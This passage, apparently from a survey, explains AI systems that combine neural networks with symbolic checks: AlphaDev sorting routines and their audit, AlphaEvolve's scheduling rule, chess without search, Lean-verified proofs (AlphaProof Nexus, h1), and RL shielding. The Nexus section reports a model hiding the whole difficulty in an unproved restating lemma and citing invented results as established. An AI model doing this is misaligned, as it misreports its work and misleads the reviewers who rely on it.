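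The comparison slightly favours the baselines, because a user wouldn't know in advance which of the two would do better. The second baseline is also a simple form of evolution, since it learns from earlier programs. But the result is good evidence that islands, sampling temperatures and similar machinery contribute less than their complexity suggests. Changing the kind of program the model may write (the search space) made more difference than the choice of method.

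Other evidence is mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source evolutionary system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so DeepMind's design isn't essential on those problems. The mathematician Damek Davis tried many other optimisation methods on an inequality that AlphaEvolve had improved and couldn't do better. But mathematicians soon beat AlphaEvolve's record on a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, using methods closer to the older human ones. According to the 2026 Ramsey paper, it is unclear whether simply prompting a language model would find such structures. The paper's evolved programs for two of the Ramsey numbers start from the same algebraic patterns that earlier researchers used.

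If the search space and the evaluator matter most, the people who write them do much of the work. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but their problems already had precise mathematical definitions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had left unstated and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions.

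## Auditing a discovered program before use: AlphaDev and deployed code

A program that other software will call has to work on inputs nobody has tried yet, whereas a cap set needs checking only once. An engineer who receives a program from a search system can read it, test it, prove it correct if it is small enough, measure its performance where it will run, and keep a way to restore the old version. Short sorting routines illustrate these steps well because several groups have examined the same few lines of code.

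### How AlphaDev builds a routine

Sorting functions usually split a long list into small pieces, then sort each piece with a short routine for three, four or five items. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained DeepMind's AlphaDev to write these routines in assembly code, a readable form of the processor's instructions.

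AlphaDev treats the task as a single-player game. Each move adds one instruction, such as copying a number into a register (one of the processor's few fast storage slots), comparing two registers, or copying a number only if the last comparison came out a certain way. The training program runs the unfinished routine on test inputs and gives the network the code and the resulting contents of the registers and memory. The network then guides an AlphaZero-style search for the next instruction. The reward combines correctness on the test inputs with speed, which the team measured either by counting instructions or by timing the routine. Timing every candidate would be slow, so a second value output predicts the running time, and the team timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

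| Items to sort | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

The routines for an exact number of items contain no branches, so the processor runs every instruction and a shorter routine is usually faster. The others have to branch on the length of the list, and among those for up to five items, the shorter ones tended to be slower. When the team rewarded measured speed instead of short length, AlphaDev's branching routines ran 4–6% faster than the human versions. On a competitive programming problem, its fastest program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human version, but ran about 12% faster because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

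### Reading 17 instructions

The three-item routine is short enough to prove correct by reading it. Call the items a, b and c, in their original order.

| Instructions | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Load b and c, and put the smaller in register S and the larger in register L |
| 7–11 | Load a, put the smaller of a and L in register M, and leave the larger in L |
| 12 | Write L to the third place |
| 13–15 | Compare a with S. If a is no larger, copy S into M; otherwise copy S over a |
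| 16–17 | Write M to the second place and a's register to the first |

If a is no larger than S, the routine writes a, S, L. If a lies between S and L, it writes S, a, L. If a is larger than both, it writes S, L, a. In all three cases, the output is in order and contains every item.

The human benchmark is a sorting network, a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps. It needs six instructions to load and store the items and four for each of its three swaps. The last swap compares M with S and has to copy M first. AlphaDev's routine skips the copy by using a, which is still in its register, in place of M. This works because M and a differ only when a is larger than L, and in that case S comes first whichever one is used.

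### Thirteen orderings

Testing can also settle the question completely. A routine that only compares and moves its items makes the same comparisons and moves on 1, 2, 2 as on −7, 40, 40, so one test for each possible ordering covers every input. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings. Six have all three numbers different, six have exactly two equal (three choices for the pair, which may be smaller or larger than the third number), and one has all three equal.

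Testing a three-item sorting routine on the six orderings without ties is not enough. Suppose a routine counts how many items are smaller than each item and moves the item that many places from the start of the list. This works whenever the numbers differ. On 5, 7, 5, it sends both fives to the first place and the seven to the third, but nothing overwrites the original seven in the middle. The output is 5, 7, 7, which has lost a five.

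The number of cases grows quickly, to 541 for five items and 545,835 for eight. A sorting network needs fewer tests, because one that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. This shortcut fails for assembly routines in general. Mankowitz and colleagues print a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. For lists of six to eight items, they used the shortcut only after proving that it holds for routines whose conditional copies meet an extra condition. A variant of AlphaDev with MuZero's learned model then found routines one to three instructions shorter than the human ones.

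Thirteen correct outputs also don't show that a routine leaves the surrounding program's data intact. Assembly code inside a C++ function has to list the registers it changes so that the compiler doesn't keep other values in them. The 28-instruction routine for sorting four items, in the same supplement, changes register r10 but doesn't list it. It could sort all 75 possible orderings in a test and still overwrite a number that the calling program needs.

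### Is it the shortest, and did it take learning?

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved, by a brute-force search of about 10³² programs in just over three days, that no three-item sorting routine has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) replied with two shorter ones in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It takes up less space but runs 20 instructions on most inputs, because it runs the loop twice unless the third item is already the largest. The other has 15 instructions and no loop, and looks up each item's destination in a small table.

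Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explained most of the disagreement. They allowed only copies, comparisons and conditional copies, and left out the six loads and stores. An exhaustive search found a minimum of 11 instructions for three items, or 17 with the loads and stores. The original claim therefore holds for that set of instructions, which Ullrich and Hack presume AlphaDev used, but not for the processor's full set. For four items they proved a minimum of 20, or 28 with loads and stores, which is why AlphaDev only matched the human benchmark there.

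Their search used no neural network and ran on an ordinary notebook.

| Items | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

These times come from a setting that may discard some of the shortest routines, and the search uses rules of thumb written specifically for sorting, whereas AlphaDev started with less built-in knowledge. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that finding short routines without branches doesn't require learning. It doesn't cover branching code, which Ullrich and Hack did not attempt. AlphaDev beat a random search on branching code even when that search started from a good program.

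The notebook search also has a gap in its testing. Testing only orderings without ties isn't enough to verify a routine, even one built from Ullrich and Hack's instructions, although they say it is. One counterexample uses two items, x and y, and a spare register that holds 0. If x is smaller, the routine copies x to the spare; if y is smaller, it copies y to the spare and x over y. It then copies the spare over x. This sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly but turns 1, 1 into 0, 1. The three-item routine they print does handle ties, and their minimum lengths still hold, because a correct routine must at least sort lists without ties. Anyone who takes another routine from their collection should test it on all 13 cases, including those with ties.

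An exhaustive search also makes speed easier to judge. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 of the shortest routines for sorting three items, and the slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest. AlphaDev's ranked 1,494th in their test, slightly behind a simple hand-written C++ version. Neri had also found that AlphaDev's took 6–29% longer than a plain C++ version, depending on the compiler and processor. When Ullrich and Hack timed the routines on their own, Neri's best entry was slower than AlphaDev's, but it was faster inside quicksort and merge sort, two standard ways of sorting long lists. An engineer would therefore have to time the candidates inside the actual sorting function.

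### Into the C++ library

DeepMind proposed its sorting routines for libc++, LLVM's C++ library, on 24 January 2022, well before the AlphaDev paper appeared. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022) said that the functions came from reinforcement learning. The developers had translated the assembly into ordinary C++, and for sorting five items they chose a 43-instruction routine over the 42-instruction one because it gave more efficient C++. LLVM's maintainers could therefore read the code they accepted and recompile it for other processors.

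libc++ implements AlphaDev's saving as a short function that requires its second and third items to be in order already. If called on 3, 2, 1, it would return 3, 2, 3. The three-item sorting routine orders the second and third items before calling it, so the result is correct. A reviewer has to check that every other caller does the same.

Mankowitz and colleagues reported that the new routines were up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The 70% figure compares them with the library's old code, which used branches. Processors guess which way a branch will go and lose time when they guess wrong. The saved instruction probably accounts for little of the gain. In Ullrich and Hack's test, a hand-written routine with three branches took 27.7 milliseconds, one with swaps took 6.6, and AlphaDev's took 6.7. The gains also depended on the hardware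 and the data. On Intel's Skylake processors, sorting 262,144 decimal numbers became 1.2% slower.

Outside tests can be just as selective. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) used AlphaDev's routines in quicksort and measured a 1.5-fold speed-up over the classical version, but on lists of 10,000 items that were already in order.

Small timing tests can mislead even the people who maintain the code. Kutenin (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, recalled that when Google introduced a related change to the library's sort, the gain on its computers was 10–15%, much less than in small tests, where the data is already in the processor's fast memory.

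The same discussion shows why it is useful to be able to restore an earlier version. In August 2024 a developer tidied the sorting code, and in September a user, joanahalili, reported that sorting small lists had become slower. The project withdrew the change. Klauser (2024), in *Reapply Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, restored it on 30 October, noting that the change had also fixed an earlier slowdown. People wrote both versions, but a discovered routine needs to be just as easy to replace. The project could switch quickly because it kept a record of every version and the sorting function gave the same results with either.

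### A scheduling rule at Google

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are idle, those cores go to waste. Novikov and colleagues describe a rule that AlphaEvolve developed from the one already in use. For each machine, let p be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

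−(p + m + m/p + p/m)

and the machine with the highest score is preferred. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | p | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 GB | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3.6 |
| B | 40 | 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 36 idle cores and only 4 GB of memory. The two ratios are smallest when p and m are equal, so the rule ranks machines higher if the job would use them evenly. The other two terms rank emptier machines higher, which puts C ahead of A.

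Reading the code also turns up two things to ask about. The published version calls p and m "residuals", which suggests what would be left over, but they represent what the job would take. If a job requests no memory, m is zero and the rule would divide by zero. Google may rule out such jobs elsewhere, but the function does not exclude them.

Novikov and colleagues say they chose this rule over a neural policy because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the neural policy. The reasons other than performance are convincing for a rule this short, since an engineer can work out by hand why a job went to machine C. Borg uses the rule only to rank machines that can already run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine without room for it.

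The team tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across the fleet. Google says the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources on average. Outsiders can check the formula but not the 0.7% figure. The rule is tailored to Google's workloads, so another company would need to run its own simulation.

### Chips, compilers and the claims of May 2026

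Google's other changes needed different checks, depending on what a mistake could do.

| Change | How the team checked it | Gain, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks | Timed it on input sizes left out of the search; the arithmetic stays the same | 23% faster; 1% off Gemini's training time |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Verification methods and review by the chip's designers | No figure |
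| Compiler-generated code for attention, a central operation in language models | Compared outputs with the original on random inputs; experts then confirmed it for all inputs | 32% faster |

The circuit change removed unnecessary bits. AlphaEvolve proposed it in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use, so the designers could review it as they would a colleague's suggestion. Google's standard design tools later found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was finding it earlier. Verification matters more for a circuit than for a scheduling rule, because a company can withdraw a rule in minutes but can't easily replace a faulty circuit in a finished chip.

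In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a longer list of gains. Google said AlphaEvolve had cut by 20% the extra data that its Spanner database writes to storage, and had suggested compiler improvements that make software take up nearly 9% less space. FM Logistic, a delivery company, reported routes 10.4% more efficient. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described a circuit for the next generation of TPUs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it straight into the chip. All of these figures come from Google or its customers, and the announcement doesn't include the code or explain how anyone verified the circuit. Experts are least likely to catch an error by reading a design that surprises them, so the safety of such a design depends more on formal verification.

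Some of the claims are also weaker than they first appear. AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find workable plans for electricity grids in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, but Kohli and Vahdat's *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* describes this result as a demonstration in simulations.

### How far reading gets an auditor

Short discovered programs are often readable, and people noticed the symmetry behind FunSearch's best cap-set bound by reading one. AlphaDev's routines were clear enough that Justine (2023), a C library author, wrote about them in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* within days of the announcement. These programs are a few dozen lines at most, whereas AlphaEvolve's can be much longer and harder to follow.

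Even a short program can be obscure. AlphaDev also wrote a routine for VarInt, a format that stores a number in groups of seven bits and uses the eighth bit of each byte to mark whether another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 172 and 2. The first is at least 128, so another byte follows. Subtracting 128 leaves 44, and 44 + 2 × 128 = 300. Programmers normally test the marker with one instruction and clear it with another. AlphaDev's routine does both with one instruction that adds a negative number, because the processor records the outcome in a flag that later instructions can read. The routine is about three times faster than the human benchmark, but a reader who doesn't know the trick won't see why the program adds that number.

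Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for correct answers from this decoder on 80 inputs covering common uses. A decoder's correctness depends on the actual values, not just their order as in sorting, so passing on 80 inputs leaves billions untested. A laptop could test all 4.3 billion 32-bit values in minutes, and an auditor would also want to try malformed data, which an attacker might send.

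Reading the code helps even less when the code is only used to build or train a neural network. This is true of several of Google's 2026 examples, including the electricity-grid model, a DNA-sequencing model and a large model at the payments company Klarna. An auditor can read every line that AlphaEvolve changed and learn how the company built or trained the network, but must still test the network's answers one by one.

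## How these systems compare with ones that drop the symbolic part

An engineer auditing a program or a mathematician checking a proof with a kernel relies on a symbolic part that the developers chose to include. If a network could do equally well alone, including that part would mean giving up some strength, money or time. The size of this loss depends on what the symbolic part does. It can help find an answer, supply the examples or rewards a network learns from, or check the finished result. Developers can drop one of these jobs and keep the others.

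### Chess without search

Chess gives the cleanest measurement of what search adds. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The team then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once and plays the best, without examining any replies.

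The team rated it in a tournament against versions of AlphaZero and Leela with and without search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Rates every legal move once | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's new network | – | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16 | – | – | 2,935 |

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move, and Stockfish had 1.5 seconds. With search, Leela's rating was 440 Elo points higher than its best result without it, so by the Elo formula Leela without search would score about 7 points in 100 games against Leela with search. DeepMind's network, also without search, would score between 2 and 3 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Tournament engines search for much longer, so the full gap is probably larger.

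The ratings are anchored to the network's results against other programs on Lichess. In fast games against people there, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that bots would play on, that ratings for the two groups may not be comparable, and that bots exploit the network's tactical mistakes more severely. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the 2,895 beside ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela with search. Those engines earned their ratings against other computers, so the differences between their ratings and the network's are not meaningful.

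In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Leela network with 191 million weights that reached a rating of 2,466 without search. Their tournament included the same DeepMind networks, which scored within 20 points of their earlier ratings, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. The new network is about 170 points stronger than DeepMind's but still about 390 weaker than the older Leela with 400 simulations, so it has not so far made search unnecessary. In the full engine, which does search, it added over 100 Elo compared with a convolutional network of similar size, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

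Both networks that play without search learned from programs that search. DeepMind's learned from Stockfish's estimates, and Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which an earlier Leela searched 600 positions per move. They found that the strength of the searching player that produced the games mattered far more than the kind of network it used.

DeepMind's network also needed explicit code to finish its games. Its training data gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, so it could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without completing either, and could end up drawing or losing. The team therefore added a rule that played Stockfish's top move when the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. A second rule handled draws by repetition, which the network could not detect because it received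 only the current position.

A chess network without search gives a reviewer a winning chance for each of about thirty legal moves, but no expected replies. Even its top score doesn't prove a mate. Dropping the search loses both playing strength and the exact check, but it saves computation because rating every legal move takes about thirty calls to the network, compared with up to 400 for Leela's search.

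### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

In mathematics, systems that wrote proofs in ordinary prose caught up with the formal ones in a year. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42. It worked from the official problem texts and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit per session, whereas AlphaProof had needed experts to translate the problems and had taken two to three days. The model still does a kind of search, exploring several solutions in parallel and combining them, but no rules reject a bad step along the way.

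OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose model. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs, while the contest's coordinators graded Gemini's. The coordinators confirmed that Gemini's answers were complete and correct, but they didn't review the model or the process that produced them. Harmonic had Lean proofs of five problems that year and ByteDance had four, so the systems that required formal proof solved at most one fewer problem than those that didn't.

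By 2026 both approaches could solve all six of the contest's problems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect 42 under the contest's official grading, a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) distinguishes these results from the perfect scores in the investor's unofficial test, where AI agents did the grading. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a simple program for working with Lean, and the model proved all six problems for about $8 each. That figure excludes the cost of translating the problems into Lean, because they used statements that Axiom Math had written. Huawei and Xiaohongshu did not announce their costs, so outsiders can't tell whether the Lean proofs cost more.

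Some entrants replaced the formal check with a learned one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an entry based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that used no formal prover or other outside tools. Versions of one model wrote, verified, graded and refined the proofs. Such a verifier can catch many errors, but it may miss mistakes that the proof-writing model also tends to make.

Human grading is practical at an Olympiad because there are six problems with known solutions and a marking scheme. A new research proof has no marking scheme, and an expert may need weeks to read it, so leaving out Lean saves computation but takes more of reviewers' time.

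### Finding an argument first and formalizing it afterwards

In 2026, a general model often found an argument in ordinary language and a model working with Lean then formalized it. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls these problems low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad. Lean could check whether the proof was correct but not whether it was new.

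Working in this order lets developers use the strongest general model to find the idea, but the informal and formal versions can end up differing, as Hansen's team reported of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system for the 2026 Olympiad designed to prevent this. After Lean accepts a proof, an automated judge compares it with the informal solution and rejects the answer if a substantive part of the argument has no formal counterpart. The judge's approval is weaker evidence than Lean's because the judge is not a kernel, but it checks whether the formal proof matches the informal solution, which Lean can't do.

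### AlphaProof Nexus and a plain loop

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which Chaudhuri and colleagues built around the general language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses Lean from the start. The model receives a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. It edits the file, Lean compiles it, and the model uses any error messages to make the next edit. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

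The plain version runs many copies of this loop independently. The full version can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Its copies build on a shared collection of unfinished proofs, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Lean only accepts or rejects proofs and doesn't show which of two incomplete ones is more promising, so a cheaper language model compares them and gives them Elo ratings.

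The team ran the full version on 353 open Erdős problems that already had Lean statements. It solved nine (2.5%), two of which had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean. To catch some translation errors, the system first had to prove that each definition gave the sequence's correct opening terms. People then reviewed the statements.

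Problem 125 shows why the review was necessary. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) to one that does so in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether these sums have positive density, meaning that they make up a lasting share of all whole numbers. The system found a proof under one definition of density. The team decided that the right definition was the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, and the system then proved that this density is zero.

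Afterwards, the team gave the nine solved problems to simpler versions. The plain loop solved all nine, which is more impressive because the problems were chosen because the full version had solved them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, problems 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient on the other problems whose costs the paper plots. These costs leave out the full version's spending on the 344 problems it failed to solve. Neither AlphaProof's own tree search, running alone, nor the plain loop with smaller language models solved any of the nine.

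Among the failures, the team found two patterns that would be dangerous in an ordinary written proof. The model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in different words, even when told not to. It also left lemmas unproved by calling them established results, and some of these were invented. In Lean, each such lemma carries a visible `sorry`.

### What h1 costs

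Moalla and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked whether elaborate systems around a language model are worth building. Their program, h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, see compiler errors after each edit, search Lean's library and test fragments of a proof. When a separate checker rejects the result, another call to a language model summarises what has worked so far, and the loop continues until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out. The program includes no instructions to plan, split the theorem into lemmas or consult a specialised prover.

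They compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five open Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main model in each case:

| System | Attempts per problem | Average success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus, plain loop | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus, full version | 1 | 76% | $317 |
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |

On a sixth problem, again number 125, the full Nexus succeeded, while all sixteen h1 attempts ended when Lean ran out of time. On 100 research problems with known solutions, h1 with an inexpensive open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions at an estimated limit of under $0.30 per problem. Across 707 benchmark problems, Moalla and colleagues found only two that a specialised system solved and h1, with comparable or newer models, did not. They were testing their own system, several of the costs are estimates, and a model may have seen some of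 the older problems in training. The AlphaProof comparison is also between a 2026 language model and a much older prover. But the Nexus result is consistent with DeepMind's finding that the plain loop does well.

The details of the loop still made a large difference. On 100 Putnam problems, h1 solved 69, while a rival loop that used the same model and budget but rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback solved 18. Without its tools for searching the library and testing fragments, h1 solved 49.

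All the systems in these comparisons use Lean, so the comparisons measure the cost of the planning and search built around Lean, not the cost of Lean itself. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same open problems with and without Lean, counting the time experts spend reading the informal proofs, and comparing how many correct results each method produced. The test would also have to cover fields where Lean's library is thin, because Nexus has succeeded mainly in areas where the library is mature, such as combinatorics and number theory.

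### The bitter lesson and its limits

The subtitle of h1, "A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving", refers to Sutton's 2019 essay, which describes how methods based on search and learning overtook those built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in human knowledge had helped at first and had satisfied researchers.

Defenders of hybrids can reply that search and proof checking are explicit procedures that people write, so AlphaZero's tree search and Lean's kernel don't belong with the hand-written chess knowledge that Sutton criticised. This is true of the kernel, which contains rules for what counts as a proof and no advice on how to find one. But the reply doesn't guarantee that any particular search procedure will remain useful. AlphaProof's tree search is as general as AlphaZero's, yet it solved none of the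 nine Erdős problems without a language model.

Search helps more in chess than in theorem proving, probably because a program can generate every legal reply with very little computation, and overlooking one reply can lose the game. In a proof, a language model can choose a lemma that would take AlphaProof dozens of tactics to reach, and can drop a bad idea before sending anything to Lean. The process still relies on human knowledge, because h1's models look up theorems in a library that people wrote. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their tools by hand, and suggest that models may eventually build better ones.

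The symbolic part's value in training is harder to judge. AlphaProof's training relied on Lean, and the chess networks that play without search still needed training data from a program that searches. Gemini's Olympiad version reached gold-medal standard without producing formal proofs. It trained on theorem-proving data and a collection of good written solutions, but Google hasn't said how it decided which proofs to reward, so Lean may have played a part in its training.

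Better networks don't remove the need for a final check in Lean. If a model's proofs are right 99 times in 100, a mathematician who receives one still can't tell whether it is wrong without checking it. Lean also checks disproofs, which can reveal a mistake in how a statement was formalized. While working on open problems, h1 disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago, because the Lean version was missing a condition.

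## Steering a system through its symbolic part

Lean can reject a proof, and an auditor can read a program, only after a system has produced it. To limit a system in advance, people have to edit one of its explicit parts. Across the systems described so far, they can edit five such parts.

| What people change | What they can be sure of | Retraining | What stays unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | Every move played is legal under the new rules | Not needed for legal play, but needed for strong play | Strength and style |
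| Allowed actions | No blocked action reaches the world | None | What the system does instead, and whether the list of blocked actions is long enough |
| Objective | The new scoring applies to every result | Needed for a game network, but not for a program search | How the system earns its score |
| Search budget | Time or cost stays under the cap | None | Which answers change |
| Specification | An accepted proof establishes the new statement | None | Whether the system finds a proof |

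### Chess under altered rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) made nine small changes to the rules of chess, one at a time. For each version, they trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for a million steps with the same settings, then had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. The table shows six of the versions. The rook's value, in pawns, comes from a formula they fitted to predict game results from the pieces on the board.

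| Rule | White's average score | Value of a rook | Games that used the new move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 5.63 | – |
| No castling | 53.3% | 5.02 | – |
| Pawns advance only one square at a time | 51.6% | 5.36 | – |
| Stalemate wins | 53.0% | 4.76 | – |
| Pawns may always advance two squares ("torpedo") | 56.8% | 3.58 | 94% |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 52.8% | 2.99 | 99.6% |
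| Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 5.34 | 52.5% |

The programmers could have changed the rules and kept the old network. The system would still have played legal moves, but the network would often have guided the search poorly. A network trained on ordinary chess gives sideways pawn moves no probability, so the search would rarely try them. Its guesses also become less accurate when moves are removed. When pawns can advance only one square, the retrained network puts 60% of its first-move probability on four pawn moves, while the ordinary network gives those moves a total of 13%.

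The team could not tell in advance how a rule would change play. A ban on castling might have encouraged attacks by exposing the opponent's king, or discouraged them by exposing the attacker's own. Trained under the ban, AlphaZero drew fewer games than in ordinary chess. When the ban covered only the first ten moves, AlphaZero mostly kept the position closed until it could castle. Kramnik, who assessed the games for the study, found this style slower and less attractive. Letting pawns move backwards made some play more aggressive, because a player could push a pawn forward knowing that it could return.

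Nobody knows exactly how strong the nine new players are, because no other programs existed to test them against. The team assumed they were of similar strength because the rule changes were minor. In MuZero, changing the rules would restrict only the move actually played, since the search uses a learned model.

### Blocking actions with a shield

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and it may take dangerous actions both during and after learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a small program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation of a stated rule.

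Their example is a controller that learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank cheaply by opening and closing an inflow valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. People write these requirements as formulas in temporal logic, in which G means "always" and X means "one second later". One of them is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

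If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. Software turns the formulas for rules like this into an automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that tracks whether the system has broken a rule.

The shield also needs a model of the environment. In this model, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The software combines the model with the automaton into a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The software then finds every state from which the controller can always stay safe, and the shield blocks any action that might take the system out of those states.

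At 93 litres the shield lets the valve open, because the level can rise by at most 6 litres in three seconds, to 99. At 94 litres the level could reach 100, so the shield keeps the valve shut. The shield also prevents the valve from closing below 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before the valve may open again. This lookahead matters in many settings. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

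Suppose a pressure surge raises the inflow to 3 litres a second. The shield lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 102. The proof is still correct, but only for a tank whose inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second. Alshiekh and colleagues designed the shield to count any observation the model rules out as a win for the controller, so once the shield detects such a surge, it stops blocking anything.

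Engineers can protect against surges by assuming a larger maximum inflow, but the valve then has to stay shut more often. If the maximum is 3 litres a second, the shield lets the valve open only when the tank holds 90 litres or less. At 10 litres a second, the limit falls to 69 litres. At 33, the valve could never open safely, so the tank would eventually run dry and no shield could satisfy the rules. In general, a model that allows for more possibilities is less likely to be wrong, but it can leave the system with no permitted action.

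A shield can offer the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement also works on a policy that is already trained, with no retraining. The shield has to stay on, though, because a learner whose mistakes were always corrected may never have learned to avoid them. In simulations that included the tank, a small car and the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shielded learners kept to the rules and usually learned faster than unshielded ones. In *Seaquest*, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. A shield on a real machine would depend on sensors, which can fail.

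*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) develops the method further for safety rules with adjustable parameters. The hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early works like a shield, but it did not need an uncertain model because the rules of Go are exact.

### Changing the objective, the budget or the specification

Changing the objective changes what a system aims for, but it doesn't control behavior that has no effect on the score. AlphaZero's reward counted a slow win the same as a quick one. In a chess variant where players can capture their own pieces, AlphaZero sometimes needlessly took its own queen when it was already winning. Where stalemate counted as a win, it often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated. These habits didn't affect its results. To get quick wins, the team would have had to change the reward and train the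 network again. Users of a program search such as AlphaEvolve only need to rewrite the evaluator and rerun the search, though the new evaluator may also have loopholes.

A user can set an exact limit on a system's search budget, but can predict only the general effect on its answers. When Tomašev and colleagues gave AlphaZero a minute per move instead of a second, every version of chess they tested produced more draws, and White's average score in torpedo chess fell from 56.8% to 54.0%. Moalla and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, using h1, the simple program for writing Lean proofs, solved 66 of 100 research problems with a limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150, but a user couldn't have known beforehand which additional problems it would solve.

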